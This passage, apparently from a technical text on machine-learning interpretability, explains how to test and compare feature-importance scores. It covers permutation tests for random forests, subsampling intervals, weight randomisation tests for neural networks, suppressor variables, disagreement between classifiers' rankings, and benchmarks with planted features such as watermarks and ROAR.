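Breiman and Cutler proposed a quick test that treats the scaled permutation score as a z-score and calls a feature significant if its score exceeds a cut-off such as 1.64. The scaled score rises with the number of trees and falls as the data set grows, so the test is more likely to detect a relevant feature when the forest is large and the data set is small. Strobl and Zeileis found that the chance of detection dropped to zero when the data set was large and the forest was small.

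The test fails because its standard error covers only the variation between forests grown from the same data, not how much the average loss would change with new data. Suppose a useless feature has an average loss of 0.001 by chance in the sample, and the trees' losses have a standard deviation of 0.02. The z-score is 0.5 with 100 trees and 5 with 10,000, so growing enough trees makes the chance result statistically significant.

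*Permutation importance* (Altmann and colleagues, 2010) proposed a test that shuffles the class labels instead. *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data* (Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix, 2015) describes the procedure. The analyst shuffles the labels, grows a new forest, records all the scores and repeats this many times. A feature's p-value is the share of its scores under shuffled labels that exceed its real score. A feature with 20 categories is thus compared only with itself, so the test works even for impurity importance. Fitting a bell curve or a similar distribution to the shuffled scores reduces the number of forests needed, but the p-value then depends on choosing the right distribution.

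The test compares the real data with shuffled data in which no feature matters, so it can miss weak features when the score is impurity importance, which divides a fixed total among the features. With shuffled labels, 23 similar features would each get about 4.3% of the total. If protein gets half the total in the real data, the other 22 average 2.3%, so a feature with a weak but real effect may score lower than it did with shuffled labels.

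Shuffling one feature at a time and growing new forests preserves the other features' effects. Janitza and colleagues describe such a test by Hapfelmeier and Ulm, who used 400 forests per feature. The chia data would require 9,200 forests. *Efficient permutation testing of variable importance measures* uses sequential tests, which stop once the answer is clear. For example, if 30 of the first 50 shuffled scores exceed the real one, there is little point in computing another 950. In simulations, these tests kept the false-positive rate at the chosen level with far fewer shuffles.

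Janitza and colleagues estimate the distribution of chance scores without the shuffled forests. They reason that a feature with a negative score is almost certainly useless, so the negative scores form the lower half of that distribution, and their mirror image can stand in for the upper half. Suppose 400 of 1,000 genes score below zero and 20 score exactly zero. Adding the 400 mirrored scores to these gives 820 chance scores. If eight of them exceed a gene's real score, its p-value is about 0.01.

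This test assumes that chance scores are symmetric around zero and that the data contain many useless features. The usual out-of-bag scores don't meet its requirements, so Janitza and colleagues divide the cases into equal parts and score each part with a forest trained on the others. In their simulations, the test controlled false positives, detected real effects about as well as Altmann's or better, and took much less time. The test would be useless for the chia data, where perhaps three of the 23 features would have negative scores, and mirroring those around zero would give only six chance scores to compare with.

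### Intervals from small subsamples

A confidence interval shows how precisely a forest's importance score is known, which a p-value does not. Ishwaran and Lu (2018), in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, calculate intervals by growing forests on small random subsets of the data. They explain that the usual bootstrap, which draws full-size data sets with replacement, is unsuitable here because each tree then draws from data that already contain duplicates. One copy of a case can be out-of-bag while the tree trains on another. Only 16.4% of the cases are absent from a given tree's training data, compared with the usual 36.8%.

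One method estimates the standard error of an importance score by drawing subsets of the cases without replacement and computing the score in each. It then multiplies the standard deviation of those scores by √(b/n), where b is the size of a subset and n is the total number of cases. With 2,500 cases and subsets of 50, a standard deviation of 0.10 gives a standard error of 0.014. A feature that scores 0.05 on the full data then has a 95% interval from 0.022 to 0.078.

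The calculation assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed and that their spread shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Ishwaran and Lu tested it on 12 simulated regression problems with 250 cases and 20 features. With subsets of about 16 cases, the intervals were too narrow for strong features. The delete-d jackknife, a variant that measures the spread around the full-data score, did better because it also includes the systematic difference between scores from small and full samples. With subsets of about 63 cases, the simpler method's 90% intervals contained the true value 92% of the time on average, while the jackknife's contained it 97% of the time and were wider than necessary.

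For classification, Ishwaran and Lu recommend measuring error with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between predicted probabilities and actual classes. On breast cancer data, the Brier score was stable after 20,000 trees, while the share of misclassified cases was still fluctuating. Their "true value" is the score that forests approach as the numbers of cases and trees grow, so a feature whose interval lies above zero may still be merely correlated with a real predictor.

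### The t-statistic for a centroid gap

Centroid separation needs no simulation, because a standard formula gives its standard error. Let the gap be the difference between two class averages, measured in standard deviations within the classes, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of cases. Then

t = gap / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With 50 cases per class, the square root of 2/50 is 0.2, so a gap of 0.4 gives t = 2. Dividing by the overall standard deviation instead of the within-class one would only reduce the gap to 0.39. A t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction occurs by chance about 5% of the time, so about five of 100 noise features would have a gap larger than 0.4. With 500 cases per class, the same gap gives t = 6.3 and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

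The top features in a long ranking need a stricter threshold. Among 100 independent noise features with 50 cases per class, the largest gap exceeds 0.55 about half the time. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, the analyst can test each feature at the 0.05% level, which requires a gap of about 0.72. Gaps cannot be negative, so they average 0.16 for these noise features, whereas permutation importance averages zero for noise.

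Telling two good features apart takes much more data than telling either from noise. Suppose two independent features have true gaps of 0.6 and 0.5. A sample of 50 cases per class would rank them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take roughly 1,100 cases per class.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, which again fails for the chia batches. Each genotype has 300 seeds but only six measured protein values. Treating each seed as a separate measurement makes protein's t-statistic about seven times too large.

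### Retraining a neural network

Useless inputs can keep weights close to their starting values, so summed absolute weights need a baseline too. With ten hidden units and starting weights that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum for an input whose weights barely change has a mean of about 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.95. Averaging over 50 networks with different starting weights reduces the standard deviation to 0.13 but leaves the mean at 4.0. Retraining with new seeds therefore shows which scores are stable, but finding out which are above chance still requires retraining on shuffled labels.

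Olden and Jackson's randomisation test of 2002 provides such a baseline:

1. Train several networks from different starting weights, keep the one that predicts best and save its starting weights.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases and train a new network from the same starting weights.
3. Repeat this many times, computing the weight scores for each network.
4. Count how often a shuffled score is at least as extreme as the real one.

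The test works for a single path through the network or for an input's total score, and Kingston and colleagues note that analysts can use it to remove connections that don't matter. Since every network has the same starting weights, the p-value does not account for how results vary with those weights. An analyst should repeat the test with a few other sets of starting weights.

Shuffling the outcomes can also change the size of all the weights. A network that memorises random labels may need larger weights than one that learns a simple real pattern, so even a useful input could score below the baseline. The NeuralNetTools guide on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, advises against comparing connection-weight products between models. Converting the scores to shares of each network's total removes the difference in scale, but one dominant input then lowers the shares of all the others,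 as also happens with impurity scores.

Researchers still test first-layer weights in this way. *VAE deep learning model with domain adaptation, transfer learning and harmonization* describes a brain-scan classifier with 19,900 inputs. Its developers compared its average weights with those from 1,000 training runs on shuffled inputs, then corrected the p-values for the number of inputs. The correction matters because about 20 of 19,900 useless inputs would have a p-value of 0.001 or less by chance, and 1,000 shuffles can hardly measure anything smaller.

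*Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (Mandel and Barnett, 2023) bases its test on slopes instead of weights. Mandel and Barnett shuffle one input, train a new network and compare the input's average squared slope with its value in the original network. This leaves the other inputs' effects in place, but it assumes that the tested input is not correlated with the other inputs. The network must also fit the data well, or its slopes will not reflect the real relationship.

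Another way to check a ranking is to test whether its top inputs predict better than randomly chosen ones. Watts and Worner, in *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology*, used 135 climate variables to predict the presence of four insect pests in 459 regions. For each species, they trained 1,000 networks on different random splits of the data and ranked the inputs by their average connection-weight contributions. They then compared networks trained on the top inputs with networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen inputs. The top inputs gave higher accuracy in all 36 comparisons, including those with only four or five inputs.

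However, Watts and Worner measured accuracy on the training data, so inputs that helped the networks memorise cases could also have passed. The comparison supports the leading inputs as a group but not their exact order. Averages over 1,000 networks also do not show how much the ranking varied between networks.

A ranking can be the same in every run and still meaningless. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* reports this for a linear model that predicted people's ages from connections between brain regions. Even after the researchers shuffled the ages, the large weights still appeared in the same groups of connections, apparently because of correlations among the inputs. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* describes a way to allow for such patterns.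 Its developers trained many networks on real data and many on control inputs, and interpreted only the differences between the two sets of weights.

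## Comparing rankings from different classifiers

If permutation importance in a random forest and the weights of a neural network rank the features differently, the models may use the features differently, or the scores may measure different things. The rankings alone are not enough to tell which reason applies.

*The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers* (Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of this confusion. Two research teams used logistic regression, a classifier based on one weighted sum, to predict which software files contain bugs. One team tested the model's coefficients and found that measures borrowed from social network analysis were strongly related to bugs. The other team scored the features by a different method and found almost no relation. The results may differ because of the data or only because of the scores.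 Rajbahadur and colleagues surveyed 29 studies and found a reason for the choice of score in only four.

The seizure study has a similar problem. Acharya and colleagues found that features whose future values are easier to predict also tend to be more important, and that this link was stronger in some models than in others. But they note that the definition of importance varied between the models, which could explain the difference.

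### Changing one thing at a time

Imagine a grid with a row for each classifier and a column for each score. Moving down a column changes only the model, and moving along a row changes only the score. Comparing a forest's permutation ranking with a network's weight ranking changes both. To separate them:

1. Train all the classifiers on the same cases and features, and drop any that predict poorly on held-out cases.
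2. Compute permutation importance for every model on the same held-out cases, using the same shuffles. Apart from chance, differences between these rankings come from the models.
3. Take one model and compute several scores for it, such as permutation importance, refit loss and, for a network, summed absolute weights. Differences between these rankings come from the scores.
4. Train each classifier several times with new random seeds. If two networks differ from each other as much as a network differs from a forest, the type of classifier may not matter.
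5. Compare ranks, not raw scores.

Centroid separation cannot reveal a difference between models, because it comes from the data alone and is the same for all of them.

Raw scores are not comparable because a summed weight of 3.2 and an accuracy loss of 0.13 have no common unit. Even accuracy losses are hard to compare between models. With two equally common classes, a model that is 95% accurate can lose about 45 percentage points before it does no better than guessing, while one that is 60% accurate can lose only about 10. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 said that values from different explanation methods were not directly comparable.

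### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning algorithm performance evaluation in structural magnetic resonance imaging-based classification*, applied permutation importance to six classifiers that used brain scans to tell 33 young people with bipolar disorder from 19 healthy ones. The table shows how the same eight measurements ranked for two of the classifiers. Naive Bayes is a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class.

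| Brain region | Rank in random forest | Rank in naive Bayes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right middle temporal gyrus | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Right pallidum | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Left lateral occipital gyrus | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Left pallidum | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Right amygdala | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Right transverse temporal gyrus | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Right postcentral gyrus | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Left transverse temporal gyrus | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

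Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement between two such lists. If d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and there are p features, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (p × (p² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Here the squared differences in rank add up to 122, so the correlation is 1 − 732/504 = −0.45.

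The correlation weights the bottom of the list as heavily as the top, but most readers care about the top, so the overlap of the leading features is a useful second measure. The forest and naive Bayes share none of their top three. Two random rankings of p features have an average of k²/p features in common in their top k. For the top three here, that average is 1.1, and two random rankings would share none about one time in six.

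The score and the features were the same for both models, so the disagreement must come from the models or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility with 52 people, since one more misclassification lowers the accuracy by almost two percentage points. The ranking also depended on which features were included. When Dou and colleagues removed two of the eight measurements and retrained naive Bayes, the right pallidum moved from fourth place to first.

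Dou and colleagues concluded that the right middle temporal gyrus and the two pallida matter most, because each of the six retrained classifiers ranked at least two of these regions in its top three. But each classifier had only six features, and a random ranking of six features would put at least two of the three regions in the top three half the time. Dou and colleagues had also picked out the three regions from rankings based on data from the same 52 people.

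The k-NN results are harder to compare with the forest's because k-NN initially received eight measurements, only five of which were in the forest's set. The left lateral occipital gyrus ranked first for k-NN and third for the forest, but the other measurements in the two rankings were not all the same.

### Four scores for one rule

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a brain recording with two channels. One channel picks up the signal of interest mixed with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal.

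For example, suppose the class s is 1 or −1 equally often, and n is Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The features are x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. A classifier that takes the sign of x₁ − x₂ is always right, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the class but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
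|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | 1 | 1 |
| Standardised centroid separation | 0.89 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Refit loss | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The weights are equal in size because the rule multiplies x₁ by 1 and x₂ by −1.

The input x₁ averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, a gap of 2. Its variance is 1 from the class plus 4 from the noise, so its standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24 and its centroid separation is 2/2.24 ≈ 0.89. The input x₂ averages 0 in both classes, so its centroid separation is 0.

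Shuffling x₁ removes all the information about the class, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Shuffling x₂ replaces n with another case's noise n′, so the rule computes s + n − n′. The difference n − n′ has a standard deviation of 2.83, so the sign is still right 64% of the time, a loss of 36 percentage points.

A model refit without x₁ has only noise as input and is right half the time. A model refit without x₂ can do no better than predict the sign of x₁, which is right 69% of the time, so the refit loss for x₂ is 0.31. Shuffling x₂ causes a larger loss because the shuffled values add new noise as well as failing to cancel the existing noise.

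k-NN also does well on these data. The cases lie on two parallel lines, one for each class, and with enough training cases a new case's nearest neighbours are on its own line. Shuffling x₂ would move many cases closer to the wrong line, so k-NN relies on x₂ too. Yet a researcher who ranked k-NN's features by centroid separation and a linear network's by their weights would report that the network used x₂ and k-NN did not. The difference would come entirely from the scores.

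### Where the signal is and what the classifier needs

Haufe and colleagues use such examples to argue that a classifier's weights do not show where a signal lies. They say non-zero weights on both channels prove only that at least one contains the signal. A surgeon who needs to know which brain area serves a function could cut in the wrong place by following the weights. Someone building a communication device for a paralysed patient, however, should keep the heartbeat channel because it makes the device more accurate.

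The channel without the signal can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class averages are 1.5 and −1.5 on one channel and 0 on the other, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the signal-free channel twice the weight of the informative one. This weight is useful, because adding the signal-free channel raises accuracy from about 93% to 99%. But part of its size comes from the channels' units. If the channels were standardised, the weights would be 1.81 for the informative channel and 0.77 for the signal-free one.

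Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a general version of this problem. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The class is again 1 or −1 and affects only x₁. The noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ in the two features and a correlation of c between them. The weights of the best classifier then satisfy

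size of weight 2 / size of weight 1 = |c| × σ₁/σ₂.

The suppressor has a non-zero weight whenever the noise is correlated. After standardising, the ratio becomes |c| × σ₁/√(1 + σ₁²), which is always below 1. Standardising therefore ranks the informative feature first in this design, but the suppressor's weight can be close, as in the table's example, where the standardised weights are 2.24 and 2.

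Permutation importance behaves similarly. When Wilming and colleagues measured it by squared error, the informative feature always scored higher than the suppressor, but the suppressor still scored above zero whenever the noise was correlated. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found the same weakness in experiments. Many popular explanation methods performed poorly on its benchmark of simulated data, where the important features were known. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the problem also affects common methods for explaining more complex models.

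Extreme cases may be uncommon. When simulated signals were added to recordings from the surface of the brain, features without a signal seldom had large weights.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which they call an activation pattern. In the table's example, the output is s, which has covariance 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the pattern correctly shows that only x₁ contains the signal. Because the rule is always right, the pattern measures only association with the class and can be computed without the model. For standardised features it would be 0.45 and 0, half the centroid gaps.

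Wilming and colleagues treat the suppressor's positive scores as a fault because they define an important feature as one associated with the class. By that definition, neither switch of the staircase lamp is important, although the two switches together fully determine whether the lamp is on. The permutation score of 0.36 for x₂ correctly measures how much the classifier relies on x₂, and is wrong only if read as a measure of association with the class.

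### How often the scores disagree in practice

Rajbahadur and colleagues tested this on 18 datasets about software bugs. They removed strongly correlated features, trained each classifier on 100 resampled versions of the data, and kept the five types that predicted well enough. Each type had its own score, such as coefficients for logistic regression. They left out nearest-neighbour classifiers because these have no score of their own. They also ranked every model's features by permutation importance and by SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values.

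| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance and SHAP, same classifier | score | strong agreement in almost every case |
| Own score and either shared score, same classifier | score | top feature usually differs for two of the five classifiers |
| Own scores of all five classifiers | score and model | no top feature common to all five in any data set |

In five of the 18 data sets, no feature was in the top three of all five classifiers. This test is strict, since one unusual classifier is enough for a data set to fail. But Kendall's W, which allows for partial agreement, showed strong agreement in only two data sets. The middle row of the table shows that changing only the score can change which feature ranks first. In the last row, both the models and the scores change, so the models' contribution can't be separated out.

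Rajbahadur and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to interactions between features. They simulated 1,500 cases in which five features had separate effects, with coefficients from 20 down to 0.5, and six features were noise. Every score ranked the same three features at the top, in the right order. After they added three interactions, each the product of two features, the classifiers' own scores no longer shared any top-three feature, while permutation importance and SHAP still agreed.

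That effect is surprisingly large, given that the products accounted for less than 1% of the variance of the sum that determined the class. It is hard to see why they would displace a feature with a coefficient of 20. The result needs to be replicated before anyone treats interactions as the main cause.

Rajbahadur and colleagues also recommend selecting features to remove interactions, which increased the agreement between each classifier's own score and the shared scores. Some of that increase may be due to shorter lists. Two random rankings of ten features have an average of 0.9 features in common in their top three, and two random rankings of five features have 1.8.

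GMLVQ, a distance-based classifier, stores a few typical cases for each class and gives a new case the class of the closest one, using a distance whose weights it learns. On a biological data set, GMLVQ and a random forest shared three of their top five features. However, the forest's top feature ranked seventh in GMLVQ, and GMLVQ's third and fourth features ranked 15th and 19th in the forest. The two rankings used different kinds of score, so these differences may not come from the classifiers.

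Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions. They trained a neural network on seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants to predict whether a risk-scoring program would label the person high-risk, and used six methods to explain its predictions. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 gave negatively correlated rankings of the seven facts for several defendants, even though both methods were explaining the same prediction.

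Some of this disagreement is predictable. Raw gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case. Integrated gradients agreed well with gradients multiplied by the input's value. These two groups disagreed strongly with each other because raw gradients do not depend on how far the input is from a baseline. When an input's value is near zero, multiplying even a steep gradient by it gives a small contribution.

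Overlap between lists of top features can also overstate how well two rankings agree. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often met disagreements between explanations. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They could have settled some of these cases by first asking whether they needed a slope or a contribution.

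### Why equally accurate models can rank features differently

Even with the same score and plenty of data, two good models may rely on different features, as the models built on the identical columns A and B did. This can also happen when no columns are identical. Suppose a third channel in the brain recording measures the signal without noise, so x₃ = s. A rule that uses only x₃ is always right and does not rely on x₂. A rule that uses the sign of x₁ − x₂ is also always right, but shuffling x₂ lowers its accuracy by 0.36. Reliance on x₂ among perfectly accurate rules therefore ranges from 0 to at least 0.36.

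*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models of a chosen type whose error is within a set margin of the best. If the lowest value is well above zero, every accurate model of that type relies on the feature. If the highest is close to zero, none of them relies on it much. If the lowest is close to zero and the highest is well above it, some accurate models rely on the feature and others hardly use it.

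The range depends on the type of model and the margin. A wider margin admits more models, so it can widen the range but never narrow it. Training a few dozen networks and noting their highest and lowest scores gives a rough idea of the range but will probably miss the extremes, because ordinary training is not designed to find them.

The forest and naive Bayes in the brain-scan study may be an example. They were 79.5% and 78.7% accurate on the eight measurements, yet their rankings were negatively correlated. The accuracies are too close to justify choosing one ranking over the other.

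Very different models sometimes agree on which features matter most. In *A systematic evaluation of machine learning classifiers for event-by-event background rejection*, Klimaszewski, Obara and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks and boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors, to filter false signals from a medical scanner. The same two features were the most informative for all the models and for both simulated bodies that they scanned. The smaller set had only four features, so two random rankings would have the same top two in one case out of six, and a single match would be weak evidence. Repeated agreement is better evidence that the result does not depend on one type of model.

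### What an average ranking gains and hides

Averaging the rankings from several models can reduce random error. If three rankings have independent random errors of equal size, the errors in their average are about 1.7 times smaller. The errors shrink less when the models share training cases, because a chance pattern in those cases can affect all three rankings in the same way. An average is most useful for deciding which features to measure before choosing a classifier. It is much less useful for auditing a particular model, because it also reflects the other models.

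Vascotto and colleagues averaged explanations of single predictions from k-NN, a random forest and a neural network, giving each classifier its own score:

- For k-NN, they compared the case with its nearest neighbours in each class. If its average distance in protein is 2.0 from neighbours of the other class and 0.5 from those of its own, protein scores 1.5.
- For the forest, they added up the impurity at each test on the case's path, counting trees that voted against the forest's label negatively.
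- For the network, they used DeepLIFT, which traces the difference in output between the case and a reference case back to the inputs.

They then rescaled each list so that its squared scores added up to 1, and averaged the three. Rescaling gives the lists the same overall magnitude, but it does not make them measure the same thing. When the lists differ, the average cannot show whether the difference comes from the models or from the way the scores are calculated.

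Averaging did not make the explanations more stable than those from the best single method. Vascotto and colleagues measured stability by altering each case slightly and computing the rank correlation between the old and new scores, though a stable explanation can still be wrong. Over five data sets, the mean correlation was 0.79 to 0.98 for the network and 0.66 to 0.85 for the average, which was lower on every one.

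Opposite scores can also cancel when they are averaged across models. Vascotto and colleagues point out that if two models give a feature the same positive score and the third gives it a negative score twice as large, the average is zero. A feature that strongly affects all three models then looks the same as one that none of them uses.

Averaging ranks instead of signed scores avoids this cancellation but hides other disagreements. In the brain-scan table, the right pallidum has the best average rank, 3, although neither classifier ranked it first. The right middle temporal gyrus and the left transverse temporal gyrus each came first in one classifier's list and last in the other's, so both average 4.5. The left lateral occipital gyrus has the same average, from ranks of 3 and 6. Printing the lowest and highest rank beside each average would distinguish a feature that is moderately important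 in both models from one that is important in only one.

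## When a ranking can be read as an explanation of the model

People make at least six different claims based on a feature ranking, and each claim needs its own evidence. The table shows which of the three scores can provide that evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Permutation importance | Centroid separation | Summed absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the feature | predictions change when only the feature changes | yes, if clearly above chance | no | no |
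| The model ignores it | predictions never change | no | no | only if exactly zero |
| It pushes predictions towards a class | predictions at low and high values | no | no | no |
| It decided this case | changes to this case | no | no | no |
| The feature could be dropped | refit loss | no | no | only if exactly zero |
| Changing it would change the outcome in the world | an experiment | no | only if an experimenter assigned its values at random | no |

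### What each claim needs

Shuffling shows that a model uses a feature, because it changes that feature in the records and nothing else. But changing a number in a record is different from changing the thing it measures. In the two-channel brain recording, the heartbeat reached both channels, and the classifier subtracted one from the other. Overwriting the second channel with another case's values changes the output, but if the patient's heart beats harder, both channels change and the output stays the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that examples like this cast doubt on the notion of a model "using a feature". The notion seems sound enough for an audit, as long as the auditor takes "feature" to mean the number in the record.

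A model can use a feature even if the feature's permutation score is zero. If shuffling hue makes ten correct labels wrong and ten wrong labels correct, accuracy stays the same although 20 predictions have changed. Counting changed predictions would reveal that the model uses hue, but only for the cases and values that the analyst tried. To be certain that a model ignores hue, the analyst has to look inside it and find, for example, that a network's weights from hue are all zero or that no tree in a forest tests hue.

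None of the three scores shows in which direction a feature pushes the predictions. Molnar and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance from its effect, which a partial dependence plot shows. To draw one for protein, the analyst sets protein to 22% for every seed, averages the predicted probability of G1, and repeats this at 23%, 24% and so on. The average can hide opposite responses. For the staircase lamp, the average prediction is 0.5 whether one switch is set to "up" or "down" in every case, although flipping that switch reverses every prediction. The signed gap between centroids shows which class has more protein in the data, but a model that also uses the other features may respond to protein differently.

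To find out what decided one case, the analyst has to change that case's features, but changing them one at a time can mislead. In the earlier example of a bank that requires a steady income and either savings or a guarantor, an applicant with none of the three would not get a loan by gaining just one, so this test would make all three seem irrelevant. *Local MDI+* (2025) tested a per-case score for forests by generating outcomes from a few chosen features and checking whether the scores identified them. The scores did so better than competing methods. In the paper's linear design, however, the same five features affect every case, so success there does not show that a score can be used to explain why two cases got different labels.

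Refit loss, also known as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), is the evidence to use when deciding whether to drop a feature. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) describes how to get refit losses and their uncertainty by training many small models together, without setting aside extra data.

Claims about the world need the most evidence. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. A model can diagnose the condition from the behaviour, and changing the recorded behaviour changes the diagnosis, but treating the behaviour does not change the genes. They consider it irresponsible to recommend real interventions based on such changes in a model's output.

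### What an inaccurate model can still show

A ranking can describe a model correctly even when the model is too inaccurate to be a good guide to the data. Suppose a hospital's risk model does no better than guessing and bases its predictions almost entirely on postcode. Shuffling postcode would change many predictions. That is worth knowing if the hospital uses the model, but it reveals nothing about the disease. Here too, the analyst has to count changed predictions instead of measuring lost accuracy.

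Refit loss can misstate how much an input matters in the data when the fitted classifiers are worse than the best possible ones. Suppose the best possible classifier has an error rate of 10% with protein and 20% without it, so the true refit loss is 10 percentage points. If the fitted classifiers have error rates of 18% and 22%, the estimate is 4 points. It is 6 points too low because the classifier with protein is 8 points worse than the best possible one, while the classifier without it is only 2 points worse. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that such gaps between fitted and best possible models dominate the error in importance estimates, both for refit loss and for a score based on Shapley values. It favours combining several models into one better model and computing importance scores for that model, over averaging the separate models' rankings.

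*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) gives an example with two equally necessary features in an exclusive-or pattern. A random forest with 85% accuracy gave them scores of 0.69 and 0.31, which did not accurately describe the data. Forests with 100% accuracy gave more even scores, either 0.55 and 0.45 or 0.53 and 0.47. Accuracy may not be the only reason for the difference, because the features were also more strongly correlated in the data sets where the forests did best.

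### Planting a feature with a known role

Nobody knows the correct ranking for a real model, which makes it hard to check whether a score is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. One solution is to build a model whose behaviour is known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of birds:

1. Replace the true labels with random ones, so that nothing in the original photographs can predict them.
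2. Alter part of every photograph in one class, for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network and keep it only if it is accurate on held-out photographs. It must then be using the alteration.
4. Compute the importance scores and see what share of the total falls on the altered area.

About 70 of 100 networks reached an accuracy above 95%, so almost all the importance should have fallen on the altered areas. None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, put 69% of the importance there on average when the altered area covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% if importance had been spread at random.

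Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Its attention weights set how much each word contributes to its summary of a review. The articles received 8.6% of the total weight and made up 7.9% of the words. They recommend a "dry run" of this kind before applying a method to the model of interest.

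Randomising the labels is essential. *AttributionLab* (2023) trained a network on images in which a central object and an object near the edge both revealed the class. The network was always right when shown only the edge object, but no better than chance when shown only the central one. A score of zero for the central object would therefore have been correct, even though that object also revealed the class.

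The same dry run is simple for the chia seeds. It uses two equally common genotypes, with the labels randomised and a column added that equals the new label. Any accurate classifier must use this column, and shuffling it should reduce accuracy to about 50%. Summed absolute weights might or might not rank the column first, so the test is informative for them. Centroid separation would give it the maximum gap of 2 whatever the classifier did. k-NN could well miss it, because the column adds 4 to the squared distance between seeds of different classes, while the 23 useless measurements together add an average of 46.

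In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether importance scores can distinguish a feature that a network has learned to rely on from one that is merely conspicuous. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to identify dogs. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third, none did.

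The networks trained on the informative watermark relied on it, since their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with either animal. Yet the five methods tested gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three versions. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread during training explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance score. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar pictures.

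Some of that importance may be justified, because networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when half the test photographs had one, so it must have affected their output. A more serious problem is that the scores barely differed between heavy reliance on the watermark and almost none. An earlier demonstration had used one of these methods to find a network that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, and Clark and colleagues argue that the watermark may have stood out only because it was bright and sharp. The methods they tested score the pixels of single images, whereas shuffling whether the watermark was present would have measured the loss of accuracy directly.

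### Removing the top features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs no planted features. The test, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every image, replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than when random pixels are replaced.

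Retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost when a random 90% of the pixels were removed from the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The original network labelled 0.5% of the altered test images correctly and a retrained network labelled 63.5% correctly, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Under ROAR, three common methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, were no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image did far better.

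ROAR tests whether features can be dropped when the model is retrained, which does not show whether the original model relied on them. Hooker and colleagues validated it on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the class. When they removed the other 12 first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining was wrong. But all 16 features shared a strong noise signal, and accuracy fell without retraining because the fitted model relied on the 12 to cancel it. A retrained model could cancel the noise with the remaining four. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) leaves ROAR out for a similar reason, as its benchmark is meant to test explanations of the model and not of the data.

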